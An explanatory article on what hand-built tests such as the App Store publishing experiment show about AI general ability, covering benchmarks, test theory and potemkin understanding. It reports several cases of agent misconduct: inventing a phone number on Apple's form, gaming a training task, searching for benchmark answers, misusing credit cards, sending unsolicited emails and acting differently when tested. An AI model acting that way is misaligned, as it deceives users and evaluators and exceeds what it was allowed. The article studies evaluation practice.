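# Hand-built test cases as evidence of general ability in AI systems

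## What a hand-built test is and what a pass is taken to show

A hand-built test is an individually designed task that requires complex, high-level behaviour from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Evaluators use such tests singly or in small sets, mostly on the most capable systems of the day. Tasks have included writing a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run), building a web browser from scratch and managing a small shop. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked a system to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The system succeeded with one avoidable human intervention.

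That success shows at least that the system published the app. One might also conclude that it could publish other apps, or that its builders now have a method for making systems that do this sort of work. People easily confuse these conclusions. In the longer online version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that opinion split so sharply over the compiler and the browser partly because the experimenters had not specified what they were measuring.

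### Terms

A *model* is the trained network, which for a language model takes in text and produces text. A *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. An *agent* is a model and scaffold working together through a task of many steps. Success is therefore the result of both, and it can be hard to work out how much each contributed. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes experiments in which a model with a weak scaffold produced only plans, while the same model with a strong scaffold produced valid procedures for selecting data. A scaffold may also contain much of the solution. If its instructions spell out a method, success shows that the agent can carry out and adapt that method, but not whether it could have found one.

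A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, usually many and automatically scored, that evaluators use to compare systems. A *pass* means that the system met the success criterion the evaluators set before the run. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance through better prompts, better tools or a larger budget. Poor elicitation can make a capable model fail. *Contamination* means that the test, its answers or close copies are in the model's training data, so a model without the tested ability can pass by recalling them.

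*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. A test can lack construct validity because it covers only part of the ability, or because something else affects the score, such as a fluent style that impresses graders. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that a studious scholar and an answer key both get 100% on an exam, but nobody thinks the answer key has the scholar's intelligence.

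### Broad coverage or a few demanding tasks

An evaluator can test a general ability by collecting many small items, scoring them by machine and reporting the average. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of this kind, has factual questions from 57 subjects. The items are easy to produce, one odd result barely changes the average, and different laboratories can run the same set and compare results. But each item requires little of the system, and the average doesn't show whether the system can combine its skills.

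The alternative is to pick a task that requires many skills. To publish an app, an agent has to write code, sign the app, post a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through a review it does not control. If it lacks any one of these skills, the whole attempt may fail, so a pass is evidence for all of them, including the ability to keep track of a long job. But the agent has shown each skill in only one setting. Some evaluators also try to learn a lot from a small test by using keystone sets, which are minimal sets of short questions that only someone who understands a concept would answer entirely correctly.

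Kapoor and colleagues describe a range of evaluations that starts with single questions and answers, then moves through open-ended chat, agent benchmarks scored only on outcomes, and agent benchmarks whose logs the evaluators also read. The range ends with what they call open-world evaluations, in which people judge an agent by closely studying what it did on a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings.

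The broad strategy does not cover everything. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that users can combine tasks freely (one of Burden's examples is solving an equation through poetry in Latin) and that the number of samples needed for a given level of coverage rises exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. Six features with ten settings each make a million combinations. A benchmark is therefore also a sample, though a larger one, and it may sample the wrong thing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition at all. Slightly less than half came with no reported evidence or argument for their validity. Saxon and colleagues doubt that adding more benchmarks helps, since each covers a tiny part of a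 much larger universe of tasks. Hand-built tests have serious weaknesses, but benchmarks, the usual alternative, do not settle questions of general ability either.

### Three claims that a pass may support

A *narrow claim* about an AI system is that this system, with this help, did this task. It is like the claim that a friend made this good soufflé by following a recipe, with her sister giving advice over the phone. To establish a narrow claim, one needs the finished product, the criterion and an honest record of the help. Even this can be difficult. Kapoor and colleagues concede that where evaluators allow human intervention, the line between what the agent did and what humans contributed blurs, and that headline results can overstate how much the agent did alone.

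A guest who tastes the soufflé might infer that the friend could also make a good custard or meringue. This is a *transfer claim*, a claim that the same system would also do other tasks of the same kind. The soufflé supports it a little, but she may have practised that one dish for a month. It would be better evidence if she made several more dishes with no new training, preferably ones that someone else picks. The guest would also have to say what "the same kind" means, such as dishes made with eggs or anything that goes in an oven. The claim needs more evidence if it covers a wider range of dishes.

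*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws a similar distinction for benchmarks. According to a summary by the trade outlet Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance across a broader population of similar questions. Readers can at least look at a benchmark's items and ask what population they resemble. But a single hand-built test belongs to many populations at once (iPhone apps, software projects, dealings with a bureaucracy), and unless the evaluators name one, readers will choose their own.

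*Just aware enough* (2026) uses a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, by which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed, under appropriate conditions, when it "tries". The success must also not be a coincidence, a condition meant to exclude memorised answers and tricks that exploit the test. One pass falls well short of this standard because it shows that success is possible but does not establish reliability or exclude coincidence.

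The *engineering claim* is that a method not tied to the tested task could produce the ability across tasks of that kind. In the kitchen example, it would be that the friend's evening class could teach people to cook any dish they chose. To support the claim, one would want to see the method work on several tasks and to check that it was not tailored to the tested one, as a class that taught only soufflés would be. A recent software project shows how the claim can be called into question. An engineer at Cloudflare used an AI model to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, and first reported 94% coverage for $1,100. According to Kapoor and colleagues, later analyses found that the approach would not work well for other kinds of software because it had relied on tests and infrastructure that people had already built.

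The engineering claim does not imply the transfer claim, because it would still be true if a method produced a separate system for each task and every system were useless at the others. A system's failure on a neighbouring task therefore weakens the transfer claim but may not affect the engineering claim. One well-documented run can establish the narrow claim, while the transfer claim needs results from the same system on further tasks. The engineering claim needs the most evidence, because it requires both results on several tasks and an account of everything that went into the method, including the choices its developers made after seeing early failures.

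### Why evaluators choose few tests

The most obvious reason is cost. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of the compiler at about $20,000 and the app at about $1,000. A hundred runs of the compiler experiment would cost about $2 million.

Another reason is that benchmarks become saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the leading models and those models are close to the highest score observed. To measure saturation, they divided the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty in that gap, giving a ratio R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

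I would not lean on the exact count of 29, were this a personal judgement; the method itself gives the reason for caution.

*(Correction: delete the one-sentence paragraph just above, which slipped into the first person. The text continues here.)*

The exact count depends on the settings of the analysis. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32, which widens the uncertainty. Under other settings the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only about a fifth stayed in the same class. Saturation is also not always a fault, because if the benchmark was valid, it may mean that models have mastered the task. Either way, evaluators who want to tell the newest systems apart or find their limits need a harder test.

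Evaluators may also care more about the best a system can do than about its average. Kapoor and colleagues argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. To warn of abilities that may soon be widespread, evaluators need to know what an agent can achieve with a generous budget and a person to clear incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. This is a good argument for a narrow claim about what is feasible. It gives less support to a transfer claim, because the same money and help may not be available elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues accept that when the chance of success is low, a single success gives little idea of a typical attempt.

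### The comparison with human tests

People routinely judge one another's abilities from small samples. A driving test covers a few roads on one day, but passing it allows someone to drive at night, in snow and in other cities. Universities admit students based on a few exams because, as Burden observes, they expect the results to predict later success.

Such inferences rest on knowledge about people. People's scores on different tests of cognitive ability correlate positively, and a single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). That leaves at least half of the variation unexplained, so examiners also rely on long experience of which skills go together. Researchers can look for similar correlations among AI models, but even if they find them, a model that passes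 a hard task might still fail one that people find easier. Burden asks what we should make of a chess program that could defeat a world champion and lose to an amateur. That pattern would be bizarre in a human player, so people designing a test for humans have no reason to check for it.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these inferences. They showed participants how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their estimate of its chances on another, collecting 18,972 such judgements across 79 tasks. They then used the judgements to predict people's expectations of eight models and compared these with the models' real answers. When errors were weighted no more heavily than missed opportunities, expectations fitted GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, best. When errors were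 weighted so heavily that a user should demand 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, though by a small margin (0.379 against 0.392 for the best, on a scale from 0 to 1). In one case a model correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. These models are now old and the questions were short, so the figures are weak evidence of how far people misjudge current agents on long tasks, but they do show that people's expectations can be less accurate for a more capable model.

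*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls it a fallacy of composition to infer broad competence from one narrow success, and suggests that people may be more prone to this error when they credit a model with the general capacities that underlie many human skills. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against the opposite error of dismissing a capacity because a machine does not show it in a recognisably human way. It separates competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. For example, a model may fail a test of whether it can follow someone's mistaken belief because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the relevant competence.

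## How a high-level test is designed, run and judged

Evaluators can prevent much of the confusion between narrow, transfer and engineering claims by deciding before a run which ability they want to measure, what will count as success, and how much help people may give. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes the work as defining tasks that reflect expert knowledge, scoring them reliably and checking that the results support the claims. Benchmarks need this too, but a hand-built test depends on it more because it has no other items to reduce the effect of a bad decision about one task.

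The App Store experiment is a useful example because Kapoor and colleagues documented each stage of it. It was the first test in CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project they set up to run open-world evaluations regularly.

### How open-world evaluations differ from benchmarks

Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to decide whether something is an open-world evaluation. The table applies them to a typical benchmark and to the App Store experiment.

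| Dimension | Typical benchmark | App Store experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox without real users or services | Apple's live submission system |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | A process that often takes several days |
| Number of tasks | Dozens or more | One |
| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People could clear incidental obstacles |
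| Method of evaluation | An average score | Close reading of the agent's logs |

No single dimension decides whether an experiment qualifies as a high-level test. Claude Plays Pokémon qualifies even though Anthropic's model Claude played a video game in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people judged by studying the agent's behaviour. Anthropic has also used agents in a real setting, to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, but its main aim was to get the flaws fixed. Such work counts as an evaluation only if someone systematically and publicly documents what the agent did.

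The five types of evaluation in the previous section differ in what they miss. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but users rarely ask a model such questions. Open-ended chat is closer to ordinary use, but the exchanges are short. Some agent benchmarks score only outcomes. SWE-bench, for example, has agents fix problems in real software projects and checks whether the new code passes tests, but the projects' maintainers would reject many of the passing solutions. Reading the logs of an agent's actions and reasoning shows how it reached a result, but the tasks are still predefined and run in a sandbox. Open-world tests remove those limits but are harder to reproduce. The same task can also change type depending on how it is graded. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long tasks, for expert graders, but people commonly report results from a version graded by a language model.

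The extra trouble is worthwhile mainly because benchmark scores can overstate or understate ability. They can overstate it because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on. Harbor, a leading platform for running agent benchmarks, is also a platform for reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Even if the test items stay secret, the training tasks may closely resemble them. Pressure to raise scores can also make a model less useful. Always guessing, for example, improves results on multiple-choice medical questions but is harmful in a tool that supports clinical decisions.

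Scores can understate ability when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA, a limit on requests or an awkward button. Nobody can step in to clear these obstacles across hundreds of tasks, and the budget for each task is usually small.

An AI system could pass a hand-built test without having general ability. A developer could train a model on the tested task, such as publishing an app, and an agent with internet access may find a solution to its exact task online. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that when a solution may be online, it is hard to tell general competence from a successful search.

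### Average and best-case performance

An agent's average and best-case performance can be far apart. If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. The chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*, so even an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of twenty successes in a row. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) introduces Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which challenges agents to succeed twenty times out of twenty.

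The scaffold in the App Store experiment was OpenClaw, a general-purpose system for running agents. In November 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks in which agents receive short requests and work with realistic emails, spreadsheets and receipts. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents running on the leading models failed, on average, to fully complete four in ten tasks. This is compatible with the earlier success in the App Store, because an agent may be able to do a demanding job with a generous budget and some help and still often fail at office work.

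The right measure depends on who will use the result. Apple needs to know whether agents can get apps through its review at all, since a spammer can tolerate many failures. A company that wants to hand its app releases to an agent needs to know how often the agent will fail. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate per dollar, or pass@k for a large *k*, alongside a best-case result where feasible. They completed only one full run in their own experiment, so they could not report either figure.

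### Stating the claim and choosing the task

The first recommendation is to state which capability a test measures and what success would imply. In the dispute over the AI-built compiler, for example, users complained that it could not compile a "hello world" program, the traditional first exercise for beginners, without extra setup. That is a serious objection if the claim is that agents can produce usable software, but a much smaller one if the claim is that they can work productively for a long time on a well-defined problem.

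The App Store experiment tested whether an agent could handle the parts of a software release that do not involve writing code. Researchers had already tested coding extensively, but knew less about whether agents could satisfy a platform's rules and deal with a review system they did not control. The evaluators asked for a simple app so that programming would not be the main difficulty. The agent had to sign the app, provide a privacy policy, fill in forms, prepare screenshots and a description, and respond to any objections from reviewers.

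The task was also chosen because app stores might soon face a flood of automated submissions if agents could do all this nearly unaided.

### Fixing the success criterion and the rules for help

The main criterion was whether the app was published in the App Store. This has the advantage that an outside party decides the result, and the agent cannot pass by announcing that it has finished. Similarly, Kundu explains that ThinkingBox grades the records an agent leaves behind and ignores what the agent writes about them.

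But Apple's approval is only a rough indication of quality. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and a screenshot in its store listing had visible formatting errors. To measure the software's quality, an evaluator would have needed another criterion, such as an inspection by experienced developers.

As a secondary measure, the evaluators counted how often people had to intervene, separating unavoidable interventions from those that reflected a limitation of the agent. Apple's rules required a person to set up the developer account and start the public release. The agent could ask for help at any time and could freely delegate certain steps, such as CAPTCHAs.

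Human help that goes beyond incidental obstacles can completely change a test's result. Kapoor and colleagues describe a project in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators tested whether two coding agents could train a neural network to function as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that gamed the task. With human guidance, one of them succeeded, and its network could perform some multi-step calculations it had not been trained on. A report of only the guided run would badly mislead readers about what the agent could do by itself, so evaluators need to record when, why and how people stepped in.

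The evaluators also had to decide whether to tell the agent that it was being tested, since models increasingly recognise tests and may change their behaviour when they do. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent, partly because they expect concealment to become impractical and partly because an agent that succeeds has shown the ability whether or not it knew about the test. They also wanted to explain the rules, because otherwise the agent might have avoided asking for help even when it was appropriate, and done worse than it could. Their argument is convincing for testing whether the agent could publish an app, but less so for testing how it would behave along the way, since the rules themselves may affect that.

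### Setup and dry runs

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and had broad permissions on a virtual Mac, along with accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer services. The evaluators left most of OpenClaw's settings unchanged so that the result would reflect what a typical user could expect. They added a helper agent that checked outputs and woke the main agent every five minutes, instead of the default thirty, to look for news from Apple. None of this gave the agent a method for publishing apps, so the result is more relevant to the engineering claim than a success with a scaffold built for the App Store would have been.

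Setup took about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees. The evaluators then held two dry runs, found several problems with the scaffold, and fixed them before the main run. During the dry runs, when a command stalled because the Mac was waiting for someone to grant permission, the agent took a screenshot and simulated a mouse click on "Allow".

Dry runs reduce the risk of blaming an agent for a broken tool. They also matter when interpreting the later success, because the evaluators had already debugged the setup on the same task. The evaluators stopped both dry runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, so the main run was the third attempt to prepare an app but the first to get one through review.

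### The main run

In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a simple app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app. This cost about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it.

People intervened five times, four of them for reasons outside the agent. Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as those for two-factor authentication, so a person had to handle the login. The release needed human approval, and someone had to restart OpenClaw after it crashed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure failure was a judgement call. A user relying on the same setup would still have had to notice and fix the crash.

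The fifth intervention counted against the agent. While monitoring the review, it could not find the login details the evaluators had given it earlier, so it asked for help. A team member suggested reusing those details. The agent searched for them briefly, then found an access key still stored in a hidden folder and used it to resume monitoring.

The evaluators call this a failure of memory management and say the agent could still authenticate. They seem right about authentication, but seeing an app through a ten-day review includes keeping track of the things needed to do it, so the lapse is relevant to the ability they set out to test.

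### Reading the logs

Apple asked for a phone number on its form, and the agent made one up, using a type of number reserved for fiction. It asked the evaluators for help with the credentials but not for a real phone number. Apple approved the app anyway, and the evaluators discovered the made-up number only when they reviewed the logs.

The intervention count omits the invented phone number because nobody intervened over it, so the headline of one avoidable intervention makes the run look cleaner than it was. The longer online version by Kapoor and colleagues reports two errors, which is a fairer summary. The evaluators recognise that their rules may have encouraged the invention, because they had told the agent that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. Under such rules, an agent can improve its score by guessing in cases where it should ask for help. Counting false statements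 as well as interventions would remove some of the incentive to guess.

Logs are useful for benchmarks too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 a run. The researchers used a language model to help inspect the logs and found two problems that a success rate alone would have hidden. Some agents searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards when booking flights.

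But reading logs afterwards cannot stop an agent from doing harm during a run. In AI Village, a long-running experiment where several agents pursue open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The App Store evaluators checked progress once a day, often enough to notice if the agent had stalled but not to catch the invented number. They now recommend that a second agent monitor the first in real time and flag anything unusual.

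Even a careful review may miss things, because the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is too much for anyone to read closely. Kapoor and colleagues released their logs so that others could look for anything the team had missed.

### Reporting the cost

The whole run cost about $991, and 97.5% of it was spent checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent began handing the checks to subagents (separate agents it could start for small jobs) and keeping shorter memory files. These changes cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

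The breakdown matters because the total of $1,000 per app could mislead Apple into thinking the expense would deter spammers. A spammer could check far less often and would pay for the setup only once, so the $25 for building and submitting the app is a better guide to the cost of each additional submission. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about the result four weeks before publishing it.

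Evaluators should also report cost because agents often get further with a larger budget. If an agent fails after spending $100, readers need some indication of whether it was still making progress when the money ran out.

### What the App Store pass supports

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can carry out nearly all of Apple's submission process. The agent used Apple's real system, an outside party accepted the result, and the evaluators disclosed the help they gave. This is most of what one would want from a single test used to warn app stores.

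The result is weak evidence of programming skill, since the evaluators deliberately asked for a simple app and it still had defects. It also doesn't show how the agent would handle a rejection. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to interpret a complaint, change the app and resubmit it. This is a large gap, because dealing with reviewers was part of the reason for choosing the task. A more complicated app would probably give reviewers more to object to.

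One full run also does not show that the agent can succeed repeatedly, and a later section quantifies that uncertainty. Although the run lasted ten days, the agent did the substantive work in 45 minutes and mostly waited for the rest of the time. The run is therefore weak evidence about tasks that require days of continuous work.

### Limitations of the method

Some of these gaps are specific to the App Store experiment, and a second run or a stricter reviewer might fill them, but others are inherent in the method. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do. If another model had needed two avoidable interventions in the App Store experiment, that would not show it was worse.

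No one can repeat such a test exactly. Apple may change its forms, and hints and finished examples accumulate online, where a later agent can use them, so a success next year would not be comparable with this one. Public logs let other researchers check the analysis of the original run, but they don't show whether a new run would go the same way.

Judging the results often takes expert knowledge and a lot of time, which limits who can run or challenge these tests. Poor documentation makes it even harder to tell how much of a result came from the agent and how much from people. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier open-world evaluations and found that almost all lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what was measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, and an account of cost alongside capability.

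### Later CRUX experiments

*Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (Princeton, May 2026) describes a plan to run a new experiment every one to two months. A later experiment tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that the agents completed the engineering but produced papers that expert reviewers rejected. They contrast this with the App Store experiment, in which a similar setup with an older model published an app. Publishing an app was apparently poor evidence of research ability, even though both tasks involve long stretches of technical work.

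This time the evaluators also asked twelve collaborators to predict the results before sharing any of them. Recording predictions in advance makes it harder for people to decide afterwards that a result was obvious or confirmed what they already believed. The evaluators again held pilot runs and documented every intervention, including a 24-hour extension of the deadline. They modified the scaffold only in ways that would apply to machine-learning research generally, so that it would not contain hints about the particular questions.

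Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the two research tasks with a different model and scaffold to address the concern that a faulty tool or a missing instruction might have caused the failures. The new run had similar problems, which makes that explanation less likely, although they had spent less time refining the second scaffold. The same check would be useful after a pass. If an app also reached the App Store with a different model and scaffold, the result would depend less on the details of one setup.

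In the report on the research experiment, the evaluators also acknowledge that their own views could have influenced how they designed the test and interpreted the failures. Some of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon. Their collaborators disagreed with one another about whether the agents had lacked creativity, shown poor judgement or become stuck on early conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues do not think anyone can run such evaluations without bias, so they recommend that people with different expectations about AI conduct them, both within the same team and in competing teams.

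## When a few questions can stand for a whole ability

Evaluators need to assume something about how a system could fail before they can conclude from one pass that its ability transfers to other cases. If it could fail in only a few ways, a short test may rule them all out. Software engineers studied this problem closely in the 1970s, because a program that passes every test can still fail on an input nobody tried.

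### When a test could prove a program correct

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, proved that testing can, under certain conditions, show that a program has no bugs. This contradicted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 claim that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. Their theorem concerns the rule testers use to choose inputs, such as "run every line of the program at least once".

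The rule must have two properties, which Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, define in plain terms. It is *reliable* if every set of inputs it allows gives the same verdict, so that a program that passes one set passes them all. It is *valid* if, for every error in the program, at least one of those sets would reveal it. (Validity here is a property of the rule for choosing inputs, and is different from construct validity.)

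Suppose a program is meant to double a number but squares it instead. Doubling and squaring give the same answer for 0 and 2. The rule "try any one whole number" is valid, since 3 would reveal the error, but it is not reliable, since 2 would not. The program always passes under the rule "try 0 or 2", so that rule is reliable but not valid.

If a rule is both reliable and valid, passing one set of inputs it allows proves that the program has no errors. Reliability means that the program would also pass every other set the rule allows. Validity means that if the program had an error, at least one of those sets would reveal it.

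It is hard to know whether a rule is both reliable and valid. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that even running every statement or every path through a program does not usually make a test reliable. According to Zhu and colleagues, Howden found in 1976 that no computable rule has both properties, and Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that, for any given program, every rule has at least one of them. If some allowed set of inputs exposes the program's fault, the rule is valid. If none does, the program passes them all, so the rule is reliable but useless. A tester who sees a pass cannot tell which case applies without already knowing whether the program has a fault.

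The App Store experiment has the same problem. Its rule was roughly "ask for one simple iPhone app", and a single run cannot show whether that rule is reliable.

### The assumption that errors are small

A more practical approach is to assume that programmers make only certain kinds of mistakes. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed what became known as mutation testing. The tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". The tester then adds tests until they can tell the original from every mutant that behaves differently. If the original passes all the tests, it is free of the small mistakes that those mutants represent.

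With two further assumptions, the tester could conclude that the program is correct. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write correct or very nearly correct programs. The *coupling effect* is that tests that catch simple errors also catch complex ones. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, gives a reason to expect this effect. A complex error amounts to several small ones, so a test that catches one of them may catch the complex error too, provided the others do not hide that one's effect. DeMillo and colleagues claimed only that the coupling effect holds in many cases.

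Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, concluded more cautiously that a program that passes is either correct or "pathological", meaning that it did not come from a competent programmer who understood the task well. They also proved that a small set of tests can be enough for a decision table, a simple kind of program that takes the answers to several yes-or-no conditions and looks up which actions to perform. With *n* conditions and *m* rules there are at most 2*nm* mutants, and each needs at most one test. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules would need no more than 400 tests, although it has over a million possible inputs. Under the assumptions of the proof, these tests rule out every wrong table with the same conditions and actions, including those that differ in many places.

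Budd and colleagues also give an example that breaks one of those assumptions. A program receives four yes-or-no answers and should act when the second matches the fourth, but the programmer has made it act when the first matches the third. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs are enough to expose every mutant of this program. On each of those eight, either both pairs match or neither does, so the program gives the right result. It gives the wrong result on the other eight. The tests were good at catching small slips, but the programmer had made a different kind of mistake.

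Software testers usually have some reason to believe that the programmer understood the task. Someone testing whether an AI system understands a task cannot assume that it does, so they need another reason to think that its possible errors are limited.

### Keystone sets

A school exam also tests an ability with a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask. This can work because people tend to misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. For example, a student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a formal account of when an exam works.

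Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels each string 1 (a valid use of the concept) or 0 (not a valid use). One interpretation, f₀, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, including the correct one, and F_l is the set that language models might hold. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of strings that no person who misunderstands the concept can label entirely correctly. Formally, if f belongs to F_h and f(x) = f₀(x) for every x in S, then f = f₀.

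The table shows a small invented example. Each column is a poem, and the task is to decide whether it is a haiku, defined here as any poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables.

| Interpretation | A: 5-7-5, about frost | B: 5-8-5, about frost | C: 5-7-5, about a printer | D: two lines, 5-7, about frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, correct | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Human, "any three short lines" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
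| Human, "5-7-5, but only about nature" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Machine | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

B and C together form a keystone set. B exposes the person who ignores syllables and C exposes the person who insists on nature, but neither exposes both. The machine gets B and C right but then accepts the two-line poem in D, a mistake that none of the three people would make. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding *potemkin understanding*, after the sham Potemkin villages. A question that such a model gets wrong, like D, is a *potemkin*.

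The main result is that a keystone set is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, because any wrong interpretation a model might hold is then one a person might hold, and the keystone set exposes all of those.

Without a limit on F_l, a short test would not be enough. Four yes-or-no questions allow 2⁴ = 16 interpretations. Correct answers to questions B and C would leave four, only one of which is right. With twenty questions, two correct answers would leave 262,144. The examiner in the example can stop after two questions only because people hold just three of the sixteen interpretations.

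Saxon and colleagues identify the same requirement for AI tests generally: a task supports a claim about a capability only if it requires that capability, and it may be impossible to prove that it does. Exam scores are still useful for predicting results on similar exams. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample drawn the same way. But people mostly use models for other tasks, and a high exam score predicts success on those only if the model has no potemkins.

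### Models that defined concepts but misapplied them

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all long since overtaken by newer ones. They used definitions as keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases.

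Each model defined each concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classifying:** deciding whether an example was a true instance of the concept.
- **Generating:** writing an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** changing or completing an example so that it did, or did not, fit the concept.

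To reduce the risk of contamination, the researchers wrote some of the literary examples themselves and took others from poetry competitions more recent than the models' training data. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the bias examples, the researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists labelled the posts.

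The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they did, their failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers, making 1 mean performance no better than chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the classification answers were wrong, while 0.40 on the other tasks means that 40% were. Another version of the paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but both versions give the same rates for the seven models, and those average 0.55.

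One of GPT-4o's failures illustrates the researchers' point. The model correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when asked to complete a poem whose third line had to rhyme with "out", it offered "soft", and then correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. It is hard to imagine a person giving all three answers in good faith.

### Whether a definition is a fair keystone

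*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a definition is not a keystone, and a model that defines a concept but misapplies it may just have a weakness common in people. This objection doesn't affect the formal result, which concerns true keystones, but it does undermine the inference from the measured failure rates that models misunderstand things in inhuman ways.

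Another objection in the post is that the researchers did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a similar concern by giving examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme is a convincing example, but some of the other tasks seem hard for people too. For the biases, a model had to write a passage that illustrated two named biases and avoided a third. Someone could define all three correctly and still fail. Three psychologists labeled the Reddit posts by majority vote, which suggests the researchers expected even experts to disagree sometimes. A better experiment would give the tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. If those people also failed often, the definitions would not be keystones.

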